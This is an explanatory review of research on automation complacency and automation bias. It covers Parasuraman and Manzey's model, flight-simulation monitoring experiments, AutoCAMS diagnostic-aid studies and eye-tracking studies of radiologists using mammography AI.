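Parasuraman and Manzey limited their model to errors that come from selective or inattentive processing of information. They excluded errors made by people who lack the knowledge to check the automation. For example, a newly qualified nurse may accept a dose calculated by a computer because she cannot work it out herself, so looking at the screen more carefully would not help her. Researchers who test the model therefore have to establish that their participants were able to check the automation. Reichenbach and colleagues did this by training people to diagnose faults without the aid and admitting only those who passed a test.

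Discounting also seems to fall outside the model, because a person who discounts a reading has looked at it and understood what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that researchers had treated automation bias as a decision bias, and argued that it "also depends on attentional processes", not that attention explains all of it.

Parasuraman and Manzey called the model a "heuristic framework" for further research and for designing ways to reduce complacency and automation bias. It identifies factors that researchers should study together, but does not specify how strong each one is. These limits are reasonable for a first attempt at combining two fields, although they mean that fewer results could count against the model.

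### Comparison with Lee and See

Lee and See tried to explain whether people use automation, and they made trust the central variable. Parasuraman and Manzey tried to explain whether people miss a failure or follow wrong advice. The central variable in their model is how people allocate their attention, and trust is one influence on complacency potential.

The water plant operator uses the aid on all eleven shifts, so her reliance never changes if reliance means only using it or not using it. However, how much she checks while relying on it does change. Lee and See recognised that reliance is often a matter of degree, but treated it as a choice between engaging and disengaging automation to keep the discussion simple. Their framework would be more useful for predicting whether she switches the aid off after it fails on shift 11, because the 2010 model does not try to explain disuse.

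The frameworks also differ in how they treat the operator's other tasks. If her workload rises but her trust stays the same, Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts that she will check the automation less, because the higher workload lets her complacency potential show in her behaviour. Lee and See's framework makes no clear prediction about how much she will check.

Both frameworks have feedback loops in which good experience with automation can reduce monitoring, and reduced monitoring can hide failures that would have lowered trust. They could also complement each other, since Lee and See cited an equation for how trust changes over time, while the 2010 model describes how less attention leads to errors but has no rates of change.

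Both frameworks can explain the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, Lee and See's through overtrust and Parasuraman and Manzey's through competition for attention. If overtrust is responsible, people doing other tasks as well should trust the same automation more than people who only monitor it. If competition for attention is enough, the two groups could trust it equally and still monitor it differently. Testing this requires measuring trust and attention separately.

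### The evidence for each arrow in 2010

Experiments strongly supported the influence of competing tasks. Lee and See reported that the pattern found in the 1993 experiment also appeared with experienced pilots and with infrequent failures. In another experiment they cited, giving the monitoring task back to people for ten minutes substantially improved their later detection of failures. But these results concerned how many failures people detected, which by Parasuraman and Manzey's standard is indirect evidence about attention.

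The link between attentional bias and commission errors had more direct evidence, because Manzey's group recorded what people checked. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who later accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings while the aid was working properly, compared with 89% for those who rejected it. But the experimenters did not control how much each person checked, so checking less may not have caused the errors. People who understood the system better might have both checked more and recognised the wrong diagnosis more easily.

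Correction also had direct support, because experimenters controlled who experienced a failure. The evidence for learned carelessness was more indirect. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust rose among people who had not yet seen a failure, but their checking did not reliably decline.

The evidence about complacency potential was weaker. The experiments by Manzey's group measured complacency by how much people checked, so they could not show that a separate tendency caused people to check less.

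Loss of situation awareness was also largely inferred. Reichenbach and colleagues questioned people only after they had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. Someone who could not report a reading at that point had probably not taken it in, but the questions could not show when she had lost track of the system or whether this had happened gradually over the uneventful period.

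## Experiments on noticing automation failures

Much of the evidence that competing tasks weaken monitoring comes from a flight simulation run on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used it in two experiments with 40 people, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In the main condition, people had to keep a drifting symbol centred with a joystick, move fuel between tanks to hold the right level, and supervise an automated system that monitored the engine gauges, all at the same time.

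### The 1993 experiments

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) described what appears to be the first of the two experiments, with 24 adults. The pointers on four gauges normally wavered around the centre. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the centre to represent a malfunction. Usually the automation caught the malfunction, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. If the participant didn't do so within ten seconds, the computer reset the gauge and the failure counted as missed, which was an omission error.

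In the constant-reliability condition, the automation always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for some people and 9 (56.25%) for others. In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone worked for four 30-minute sessions.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that people using automation with constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while people using automation with variable reliability detected 82%. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they practised without the automation, so the gap did not come from a difference in ability. The two groups also responded equally fast, so the variable group was not trading speed for accuracy.

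The effect was large enough for worse automation to produce better results overall. Suppose that the constant group detected 33% of failures and the variable group 82%, at both levels of reliability. Automation that always caught 87.5% of malfunctions would, together with its monitor, have caught about 92%. The variable automation caught only 72% on average, but together with its monitor it would have caught about 95%. Parasuraman and colleagues did find better combined performance with variable reliability. The difference was greatest in the last 20 minutes, when they switched the automation off without correcting anyone's expectations. The constant group then detected more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the variable group.

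### What competing tasks explain

People who only had to monitor detected nearly every failure, so they could evidently see the failures and knew what to do about them. Adding the joystick tracking and fuel tasks made them miss failures, as the attention explanation predicts. The instructions probably contributed, because participants who neglected the gauges were partly following them. The experimenters told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed, but also told them to focus on tracking and fuel because the monitoring was now automated.

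Another experiment in the 1992 report shows people shifting attention between the same three tasks. The computer took over one task for ten minutes at a time while people did the other two by hand. They tracked better when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, and responded faster to the gauges when it handled the tracking or the fuel. These benefits generally shrank with practice. People noticed only some of the small irregularities that the experimenters had built into the automated task: 50% for tracking, 40% for the gauges and 25% for fuel. These figures measure supervision only roughly, because the experimenters avoided asking about irregularities after every block to keep people from searching for them.

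Both groups had the same tasks and instructions, so competing tasks cannot explain why the constant group missed so many more failures than the variable group. The groups also did not differ reliably in tracking or fuel management, which should have suffered in the variable group if it had taken attention from them to watch the gauges. The groups may have been too small to show a modest loss, or people may have had some attention to spare.

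Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the gap from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that view hardens if they keep encountering the device in the same way. Automation that behaves consistently would let people conclude early that it can work without supervision. The best-known experiment on attention and complacency therefore began with a hypothesis about what people believe about the machine, which is close to a hypothesis about trust.

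Trust based simply on average reliability cannot explain how well people noticed the automation's misses. In the constant-reliability group, people whose automation always missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes were no better at noticing the misses than people whose automation always missed two. The constant group as a whole did worse than the variable-reliability group, whose automation missed four or five on average. The researchers called the lack of difference between the two constant levels somewhat surprising, but each level probably had only about six people, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

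Detection scores alone cannot distinguish the effects of trust from those of attention. An operator who trusts the automation might ignore the gauges when she has other tasks but watch them when she doesn't, so trust could produce the effect of competing tasks. Changing reliability might also keep people interested in the gauges without reducing their trust in the automation, in which case attention would produce the gap between the groups. Some later experiments with similar tasks measured both trust and attention.

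### A single failure

Even the most reliable automation in the 1993 experiments missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, far more than would be acceptable in an autopilot. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) therefore tested whether people would notice a single failure in either the first or the last ten minutes of a 30-minute session. Each person had either a simple monitoring task, a complex one by itself, or the complex one together with other tasks.

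More people detected the failure early in the session than late when they had the simple task, or when they had the complex task alongside other tasks. People who had only the complex task detected it equally well in both periods.

The comparison between the two complex conditions supports the attention explanation, because detection declined over time only when people had other work. It also suggests that growing trust alone doesn't explain the decline. A failure in the last ten minutes came after the automation had worked perfectly for at least 20 minutes, so trust had longer to grow in every condition. If growing trust were enough to make people stop watching, detection should also have declined among those with only the complex task.

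The attention explanation does not easily account for the simple task, where detection declined even though people had no other tasks to draw them away. Research on vigilance has often found that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch for them, and a dull display may have failed to hold their interest. People can therefore miss more failures over time for at least two reasons, and an experiment that only counted misses could not distinguish between them. Each person also had only one failure to detect, so the results show what proportion of each group noticed it, but not whether an individual's attention faded gradually or lapsed just as the failure occurred.

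### Where people looked

From the ten-second limit in the 1993 task, we can estimate how often people would have had to look at the gauges. If someone scans all four gauges every T seconds, where T is at least ten, and recognises every shifted pointer she sees, she will catch a fraction 10/T of the failures. Detecting 82% would take a scan about every 12 seconds, and detecting 33% would take one about every 30 seconds.

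But someone who scanned every 12 seconds and took in only 40% of what she looked at would also detect about 33%. Their scores would be the same, so researchers need to record eye movements to distinguish an operator who doesn't look at the gauges from one who looks but doesn't take in what they show.

In a 2005 study, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman recorded the eye movements of professional air traffic controllers who worked with an automated aid for detecting conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. Controllers who missed a conflict that the aid had also missed had looked at the radar less. Eye movements are more direct evidence of attention than detection scores are. The finding supports the step in the 2010 model from reduced attention to a missed failure, but it does not show why those controllers looked less. They may have trusted the aid more, been busier,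 or been less skilled at scanning the radar.

Looking away from the automated display does not fully explain why people miss automation failures. In 1997, Jacqueline Duley and colleagues used the same kind of multi-task simulation but superimposed the automated monitoring task on the manual one. People watching the manual task then had the gauges in view all the time, but they still missed failures of the automation.

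The two findings are compatible. People can miss a conflict because they don't look at the radar, but they can also fail to process information that is right in front of them. The overlay result fits the inattentive form of attentional bias in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, and shows that a record of where people looked can overstate how well they monitored. It doesn't favour attention over trust as an explanation, because people who trust the automation might ignore gauges in plain view as well as gauges on another screen.

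### Attention that shrinks when there is too little to do

The attention explanation usually assumes that a person has a fixed amount of attention and gives too little of it to the automation. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton proposed malleable attentional resources theory, in which this amount shrinks when the person's work demands little of her.

Their example is a driver in a fully automated car. She has almost nothing to do, so her attentional capacity falls. When the automation fails, she suddenly needs more attention than she has available, although she could have handled the same event while driving manually. For illustration, if handling the failure takes 60 invented units of attention, a driver who has been busy and has a capacity of 80 can cope, but one who has been idle and has a capacity of 40 cannot.

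Young and Stanton therefore predicted that a moderate increase in demand would improve the response to a failure by an operator who had very little to do, and that performance would be best at a medium workload. The attention explanation leads to the opposite prediction, because if tasks compete for a fixed supply of attention, giving an operator more to do can only leave less for the automation.

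Young and Stanton supported the theory with an earlier experiment in which people did a secondary task alongside their main one. They divided the number of correct responses on the secondary task by the time spent looking at it, and called the result the attention ratio. Thirty correct responses in 60 seconds of looking would give a ratio of 0.5 per second, and thirty in 100 seconds would give 0.3. The ratio rose and fell with mental workload, and Young and Stanton inferred that capacity did too.

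A drop in the ratio has another possible explanation. Someone whose main task is easy may keep looking at the secondary task after she has finished with it, because she is in no hurry. Her ratio would then fall without any loss of capacity. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to press people to respond as fast as they could and show that those with the easy main task were still less efficient.

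Young and Stanton also cited driving-simulator studies comparing automated with manual driving, in which people handled a failure worse when the car had been driving itself. Their workload was generally lower too. But the drivers also differed in whether they had a machine to trust and in how closely they had been following the road, so the theory is one of several explanations that fit the results.

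The 1993 experiments seem to count against the theory, because people who only monitored the gauges had the least to do and detected almost every failure. A defender could reply that watching four moving pointers may have been demanding enough to keep people's capacity up, and that pressing one key takes far less attention than taking control of a car. The 1996 results fit the theory better. People did either a simple or a more complex task by itself, and performance declined only on the simple one.

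A theory in which both too little and too much work are harmful can explain either result after the fact. Testing it would require keeping the automation and the failure the same, varying the other work across at least three levels, and predicting in advance which level is too low. Young and Stanton acknowledged that nobody had yet studied, with their theory specifically in mind, how people take back control after a failure.

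The remedy also depends on why operators miss automation failures. Designers should give an operator fewer tasks if other tasks take her attention away from the automation, but removing tasks would make the problem worse if she already has too little to do.

### When missing failures is good sense

In 2000, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki rejected the assumption, shared by all of these accounts, that missed failures are a sign that something has gone wrong with the operator. They objected to blaming operators for poor design and argued that looking rarely at reliable automation may be the best thing to do, even if operators miss some failures as a result. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes the passage in *Complacency*.

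Suppose an operator loses 2 points for each check, because it takes time from other work, and 100 points for each missed failure. Suppose also that a check always reveals a failure. If the automation fails on 12% of occasions, each check saves an average of 12 points, well above the 2 points lost by checking. If it fails on 0.1% of occasions, each check saves an average of only 0.1 points. Over 1,000 such occasions, an operator who always checked would lose 2,000 points, while one who never checked would miss every failure but lose only about 100. Under these assumptions, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is above 2%.

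The same reasoning explains the effect of competing tasks without assuming complacency. A person who has only the gauges to watch loses almost nothing by looking at them, so she should look constantly. If she also has a tracking task, every glance at the gauges takes her eyes off it, so she should look less often and will miss more failures. Someone monitoring sensibly would therefore show the same difference that researchers most often cite as evidence of complacency.

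Other results from the 1993 task are harder to explain as sensible monitoring. If people scanned the gauges every ten seconds, or 60 times in ten minutes, about 12% of scans would find a failure when there were seven in that time, and about 3% when there were two. Sensible monitors should look at least as often in the first case as in the second, and usually more often. Yet people with the less reliable constant automation did not detect a significantly larger share of failures than people with the more reliable constant automation. People with variable automation detected a far larger share than either group, although their average number of failures was in between. After the experimenters switched the automation off, more than a quarter of such scans would have found a malfunction, but people who had used constant automation still lagged behind those who had used variable automation.

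The variable group's greater watchfulness could have been sensible. When reliability keeps changing, checking the gauges also shows whether the automation is currently reliable, so each check is useful beyond the failures it catches. This does not explain why the constant group failed to catch up after the automation stopped working, unless those people took a long time to realise that it had.

The overlay experiment put the gauges in front of people, which removed most of the effort of moving their eyes to them. If that effort had been the reason for looking rarely, people should have noticed most of the failures, but they did not. Taking in what the gauges showed would still have used some attention, so the result weakens the argument that looking rarely was sensible but does not refute it.

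### Measuring complacency against good sense

The 1993 experiments cannot show how much monitoring would have been right, because nobody told the participants how much a missed failure mattered compared with a badly tracked target. To show complacency, experimenters would have to compare people's monitoring with the best available strategy. This would require deciding how much each error matters, telling the participants, and recording how often people looked and whether they took in what they saw.

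The comparison should be based on what people could have known. For example, an operator might lose 2 points for each check and 100 for each miss, as before, and have checked the automation many times without seeing it fail. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a chance from experience alone, puts the probability of a failure after n successes and no failures at 1/(n + 2). After 20 successes the estimate is 4.5%, so she should keep checking. After 48 it reaches 2%, and from then on checking no longer seems worthwhile. If the true failure rate is 3%, she has stopped too soon, but she has made a reasonable inference from an unlucky run. She would count as complacent under a standard based on the true rate but not under one based on her own experience.

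Changing the penalty for a missed failure midway through the experiment would provide a further test. If the penalty suddenly rose from 100 points to 1,000, sensible monitors would check the automation more often as soon as they heard about it. If some people kept checking at the same rate, something other than a judgement about penalties would explain their behaviour.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, worked out the best way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task. They also assigned a penalty to the strategies that people had used in earlier experiments. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the points example the value of a check depends directly on the chance of a failure.

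By this measure, people with constant, highly reliable automation had higher monitoring costs than others, but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this improvement was inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the poor monitoring. Their conclusion is persuasive if complacency means slackening as people get used to reliable automation, because monitoring should then have become worse. It is less persuasive if complacency means monitoring below a standard, since people can improve and still fall short of it. The total cost also does not by itself show that people looked too little, because looking too often or at the wrong moments might raise it too.

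Manzey's group could use complete checking as the standard in their experiments with a diagnostic aid, but a monitoring task has no natural point at which checking is complete, because the operator can always look again.

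## Experiments that record what people check before accepting advice

Much of the direct evidence on how people come to accept wrong advice comes from AutoCAMS, the simulation Manzey's group used in its experiments with a diagnostic aid.

### The AutoCAMS task

AutoCAMS simulates the life support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. Occasionally the oxygen or nitrogen supply develops a fault, such as a valve that leaks or sticks open. An alarm light comes on, and the operator has to find the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and meanwhile she controls the affected subsystem by hand. If she chose the wrong repair, the light stays red and she has to keep controlling the subsystem by hand until the right repair is complete.

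Her two smaller jobs are to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and to click an icon as fast as she can when it appears, about twice a minute.

When the alarm comes on, an automated aid diagnoses the fault. The readings that would confirm or contradict its diagnosis (tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values) stay hidden until the participant clicks on them. Each click reveals one reading for ten seconds, and the computer records which one. The log lists every reading the participant opened between the alarm and the decision, but it can't show whether they actually looked at it.

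### What counts as a complete check

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) worked out which steps an operator would need to take to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults required two readings and the moderately complex ones three or four. The most complex required two readings and two control actions, because two faults looked alike until the operator intervened. An operator's score was the proportion of these steps she completed before ordering a repair. A separate score covered all the readings useful for checking a diagnosis, including those that were not essential.

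The researchers took the idea of a model of ideal sampling from Moray and Inagaki, but their standard leaves out the cost of checking.

### Three levels of support

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed and managed every fault by hand. Each of the other three groups had a different aid. The first aid gave a diagnosis, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters told the students in these three groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis. The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the nineteenth incorrectly.

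Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not too difficult. Students with an aid were still more accurate overall. They diagnosed almost every earlier fault correctly, and even including the nineteenth, which the aid misdiagnosed, they were right about 98% of the time, compared with about 91% for the students without one.

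The researchers had expected more errors with more support, but the numbers were six, seven and five in order of increasing support. With groups of 14, the experiment could detect only a large difference. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots used aids to deal with ice on their aircraft. When the aids were wrong, the one that recommended a response harmed pilots' performance more than the one that only identified where the ice was.

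The level of support did affect checking. Students whose aid carried out the repair ordered the correct repair after an average of 21 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups. On the most complex faults, the students in this faster group also tended to skip the control actions needed to distinguish two possible causes. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, the amount of work automation does affects attention, which in turn affects errors. This experiment provides some evidence for the effect on attention but none for the effect on errors.

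Incomplete checking did not explain who accepted the wrong diagnosis. While the aid was right, students completed an average of 93.5% of the necessary steps. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped some of the necessary information and 11 had opened all of it. The students who rejected it had not checked reliably more than those who accepted it. In the smaller experiment by Bahner and colleagues, however, most of the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the necessary information. The 11 errors made after complete checking do not fit the view that automation bias is complacency in another setting, if complacency means skipping checks.

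### How long people spent on each reading

Manzey and colleagues therefore compared the time students spent on each reading they opened. While the aid was right, students who would later accept its wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as those who would later reject it. When the aid was wrong, the students who rejected its diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than before, while those who accepted it spent about the same time as usual.

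The researchers inferred that people pause when they notice a contradiction, so students who did not pause had probably opened the readings without taking them in and missed the contradiction. The students seemed unlikely to have misunderstood the readings, because they were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis.

The timing evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison combined the 11 students who had opened everything with the seven who had not. Some of those seven may never have opened the reading that would have made them pause. Noticing a contradiction also doesn't always take long. An operator could see a low flow rate, think "that sensor must be faulty" and move on within a second. The lack of a pause is therefore evidence only against long deliberation. Manzey and colleagues called these data inconclusive and ran another experiment to find out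 what people had taken in.

### Stopping people to ask what they had seen

Reichenbach and colleagues first reported this experiment in 2010, and the 2012 article describes the same 88 students. All of them used the aid that carried out repairs itself. Half had received one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The experimenters then asked which fault the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another.

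Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. The log and their answers together divide them among three routes to a commission error:

| Route | What the log recorded | What the person reported | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not checking | At least one necessary reading left unopened | Not needed to classify the error | 6 |
| Looking without seeing | Every necessary reading opened | Wrong values, or no memory of how they compared | 4 |
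| Discounting | Every necessary reading opened | The contradictory values, correctly | 1 |

Three of the four people in the middle row said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much too low. A normal flow was a sign of the fault the aid had wrongly diagnosed, so their answers matched the aid's diagnosis rather than the display. The fourth could not say how two readings compared, although he had opened both. The one person who knew about the contradiction could not give a clear reason for accepting the diagnosis anyway.

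The remedies differ by route. Keeping all the readings on the screen would help an operator who skips them because opening them is a nuisance, but not one who opens them and takes nothing in. Asking the second operator to write down each value might help, since she would have to read it. Neither measure would do much for an operator who knows the flow is too low and believes the aid anyway.

The classification describes what went wrong in a person's use of the information but doesn't explain why. Trust could explain all three routes, whereas competing tasks more naturally explain the first two.

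### Whether they failed to see or failed to remember

The inference that four people looked without seeing depends on their memory. A student who remembers which fault the aid blamed, and knows that this fault leaves the nitrogen flow normal, can work out the answer "normal" without remembering the display. She might have read the flow correctly a few seconds earlier and forgotten it. Or she might have read it, decided that it did not matter and remembered only that conclusion, in which case she should be classed under discounting.

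Manzey and colleagues compared these students with the 77 who had rejected the wrong diagnosis. Four of the 77 (5%) could not recall all the necessary readings they had opened, compared with four of the five who had opened everything and accepted the diagnosis. The difference is large, but noticing a contradiction probably also makes a value easier to remember. Students who had just rejected a diagnosis because the flow was too low had a good reason to remember the flow. Four students rejected the diagnosis but could not recall all the readings, which also suggests that a person can sometimes decide correctly and be unable to report the readings moments later.

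Experimenters could separate attention from memory by asking people what a reading shows while they are still deciding, although the question might itself make them look more carefully. Alternatively, they could give a necessary reading an unusual value that still fits a correct diagnosis, and ask for the value afterwards. People who had reconstructed the value from the diagnosis would give the typical one, whereas people who had taken in the reading might give the actual one. Forgetting would still produce some wrong answers, but the experimenters could estimate how many by testing people told to memorise the readings.

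The numbers are also very small. If one person in 11 discounted the evidence, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion runs from under 1% to about 41%. For the six of the 11 who had not checked everything, it runs from about 23% to 83%. Discounting could therefore be rare or fairly common, even if the experimenters classified everyone correctly. The 11 full checkers in the earlier experiment don't show how common it is, because nobody stopped them to ask what they had seen.

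### When a complete check costs too much

The objection that full checking may take more time than it saves applies here too. A wrong repair in AutoCAMS wastes at least the 60 seconds it takes. If the aid is wrong once in 19 diagnoses, as in the first experiment, a check that always caught the error would save about three seconds of repair time per diagnosis on average. Unless wrong repairs had other harmful effects, the students classed as not checking could have been right to skip any check that took longer than that.

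In the first experiment, students opened fewer and fewer of the useful but unnecessary readings and kept opening the necessary ones, which Manzey and colleagues described as optimisation. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which took the most work to check fully. Someone weighing the effort of checking against its benefits would behave in much the same way, so students who scored below 100% departed from the experimenters' instructions but may still have acted sensibly.

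Looking without seeing is harder to defend on these grounds. A person who opens every reading has already spent most of the time that checking takes, and gains nothing if she ignores what the readings show. One possible defence is that thinking about the readings takes more effort than clicking to open them. The experimenters had told students to check every diagnosis, and the students may have felt they were complying when they opened the readings, even if they did not compare them.

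Charging people for each reading they open and each wrong repair they make would test whether they weigh the costs of checking. If they do, they should open fewer readings as the price rises and seldom ignore a reading they have paid for. If many people still misreported values they had paid to see, a shortage of attention would be a better explanation than an effort to limit costs.

### Other decision processes behind apparent complacency

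The three routes are easy to define in AutoCAMS because its readings clearly contradict a wrong diagnosis, which medical images seldom do. In breast screening, specialists called readers examine X-rays of the breast (mammograms) and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks mammograms, and its designers intended the marks only as reminders to look. Readers who had decided to recall a woman before seeing the marks were not supposed to reverse that decision just because the software had marked nothing.

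Alberdi and colleagues argued that when a reader misses a cancer the software left unmarked, people often call it complacency, although several other processes could be responsible. The reader may search the image less thoroughly, which corresponds to not checking. She may break the rule and drop a decision to recall because there is no mark, which is close to discounting. Or she may demand stronger signs of cancer before recalling anyone whose X-ray is unmarked. They call this a raised diagnostic threshold, and it fits none of the AutoCAMS routes neatly, because she has seen and considered the suspicious feature, which was ambiguous from the start.

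Raising the threshold can be reasonable. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 faintly suspicious features in a year, of which 100 are cancers, and recalls a woman whenever the chance of cancer is above 5%. Without software, she would recall all 1,000, since each has a 10% chance. Now suppose the software marks 90 of the cancers and 180 of the 900 harmless features. Of the 730 unmarked features, ten are cancers, or about 1.4%. This is below 5%, so she should not recall those women. She will then miss ten cancers that she would have caught alone, which would look like too much trust in the software if considered by itself, but she will also spare 720 healthy women an unnecessary recall.

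The calculation depends on how well the software detects this kind of cancer. If it marks only 50 of the 100, the chance of cancer in an unmarked feature is about 6.5%, and she should still recall all the women. Readers are unlikely to know the software's detection rate for each kind of cancer. Alberdi and colleagues also found signs that readers leaned on the software more when a cancer was difficult to detect, which may be when they should give it the least weight.

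A screening programme can follow up only so many women, so a high recall rate creates another reason to raise the threshold. If marks lead a reader to recall more women, the reader may compensate, perhaps without realising it, by becoming stricter about unmarked features. Alberdi and colleagues point out that the reader could overcompensate, or find more cancers overall but still miss some that he or she would have found alone.

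Readers can also ignore the software when it is right. Alberdi and colleagues describe how a reader may dismiss a correct mark along with several obviously false ones around it. The reader then misses a cancer while using the software, and a count of missed cancers would not distinguish this error from one caused by excessive reliance.

The choice of remedy depends on which process is at work. A hospital might require readers to record a provisional decision before they see any marks, so that they search the whole image themselves. Alberdi and colleagues warn that the extra step could increase time pressure and make the search worse, and that it might not help if the main problem is a raised threshold.

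### Where readers look when AI is helping

Newer AI aids raise the same concern. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported an experiment in which incorrect AI advice seriously impaired the reading of mammograms at every level of expertise. Studies that record only decisions can show that such errors happen, but not how.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more elaborate experiment of this type. Radiologists read mammograms unaided, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image most influenced the AI's output. Without telling the radiologists, the experimenters moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category on a scale of how suspicious an image looks. With the heatmaps, the rate of automation bias among junior radiologists fell from 41.7% to 20.0%, but the altered ratings still biased about one in six decisions by senior radiologists.

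The heatmaps could have worked by drawing attention to parts of the image that readers had skipped, or by making the AI's reasons look unconvincing. AuntMinnieEurope relays explanations for the remaining errors that include misreading the heatmap and giving too much weight to the AI's confidence, which are failures of judgement more than of looking. A rating that is one category out is also much less obviously wrong than a wrong AutoCAMS diagnosis, so some of the readers who followed it may have deferred to a plausible second opinion.

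Eye tracking gets closer to separating the routes. Radiology researchers commonly sort missed cancers by how long the reader looked at them. A miss is a search error if she never looked at the cancer, a recognition error if she looked too briefly to recognise it, and a decision error if she looked for longer and still dismissed it. These correspond roughly to not checking, looking without seeing and discounting. The match is loosest for decision errors, because a reader who studies a cancer and judges it harmless might have made the same mistake without any aid.

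Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands recorded the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read 150 cases, half of them with cancer, according to Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening*. Their paper, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), reports that the radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which the paper calls a more efficient search. *Sharper Screening*, a summary of the study, adds that they tended to look over more of the breast before switching on the AI's marks and then concentrated on the marked areas. The numbers of search, recognition and decision errors did not differ reliably between readings with and without AI.

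Spending less time on unmarked areas helps when the marks are in the right places but is dangerous otherwise. To test the dangerous case, a British study used 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed a cancer and 14 on which it raised a false alarm (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same study, in which an eye tracker followed the gaze of ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience.

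When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 39%, compared with 71% without AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. There were 14 such cancers, so this is a drop from about ten detected to five or six. The readers also made fewer fixations on these cases and looked at them for less time. This is more consistent with not checking or looking without seeing than with discounting, because a reader has to look at a suspicious area to weigh it up and dismiss it.

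The direction of cause is uncertain, as it was with the time spent on each AutoCAMS reading. Looking less may make a reader miss a cancer, but readers also look for longer when they spot something suspicious. So if AI made readers miss cancers for any reason, their total looking time would probably fall. Better evidence would come from the first few seconds of looking, before the reader has found anything, and from a count of the cancers that readers never looked at.

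The size of the drop is also a poor guide to ordinary screening. If no mammogram was in both groups, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. A reader used to an accurate AI would have good reason to spend less time on unmarked images, but doing so in this test would make her results much worse.

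## How experience of success and failure changes checking

The feedback loops in Parasuraman and Manzey's model imply that someone who starts using a reliable aid should check it less and less while nothing goes wrong, check more after discovering a failure, and then slowly check less again. If there were no feedback and checking depended only on workload, the aid's reliability and the person's character, then as long as those stayed the same, the person should check the hundredth diagnosis as thoroughly as the first.

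The prediction of learned carelessness would be in doubt if busy people used an aid for a long time without a failure and still checked as thoroughly as at the start. The prediction that failures correct this carelessness would be in doubt if people discovered a failure and did not check more. If checking rose after a failure and then stayed high through a long run of successes, failures would correct people, but success would not make them careless again.

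A sensible operator should also check less as successes accumulate and more after a failure, so even the full pattern would not prove that anyone was complacent. By Laplace's rule of succession, she would estimate the chance of a failure at 4.5% after 20 correct diagnoses, but at 8.7% if she had also met one failure.

### Training people with failures

Manzey's group tested correction by making an aid fail during training. Two of their experiments, both published in 2008, had 24 participants each and used an early version of AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system. All participants heard that the aid might fail, but only some saw it fail before the test.

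In the experiment by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, people who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned that it could fail. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis in the test.

Bahner and colleagues used missed alarms instead. For half the participants, the aid overlooked two of the ten training faults. To make sure they noticed the misses, the experimenters had them record every fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how many they had found. The 100-minute test contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the last, and handled the other 11 correctly.

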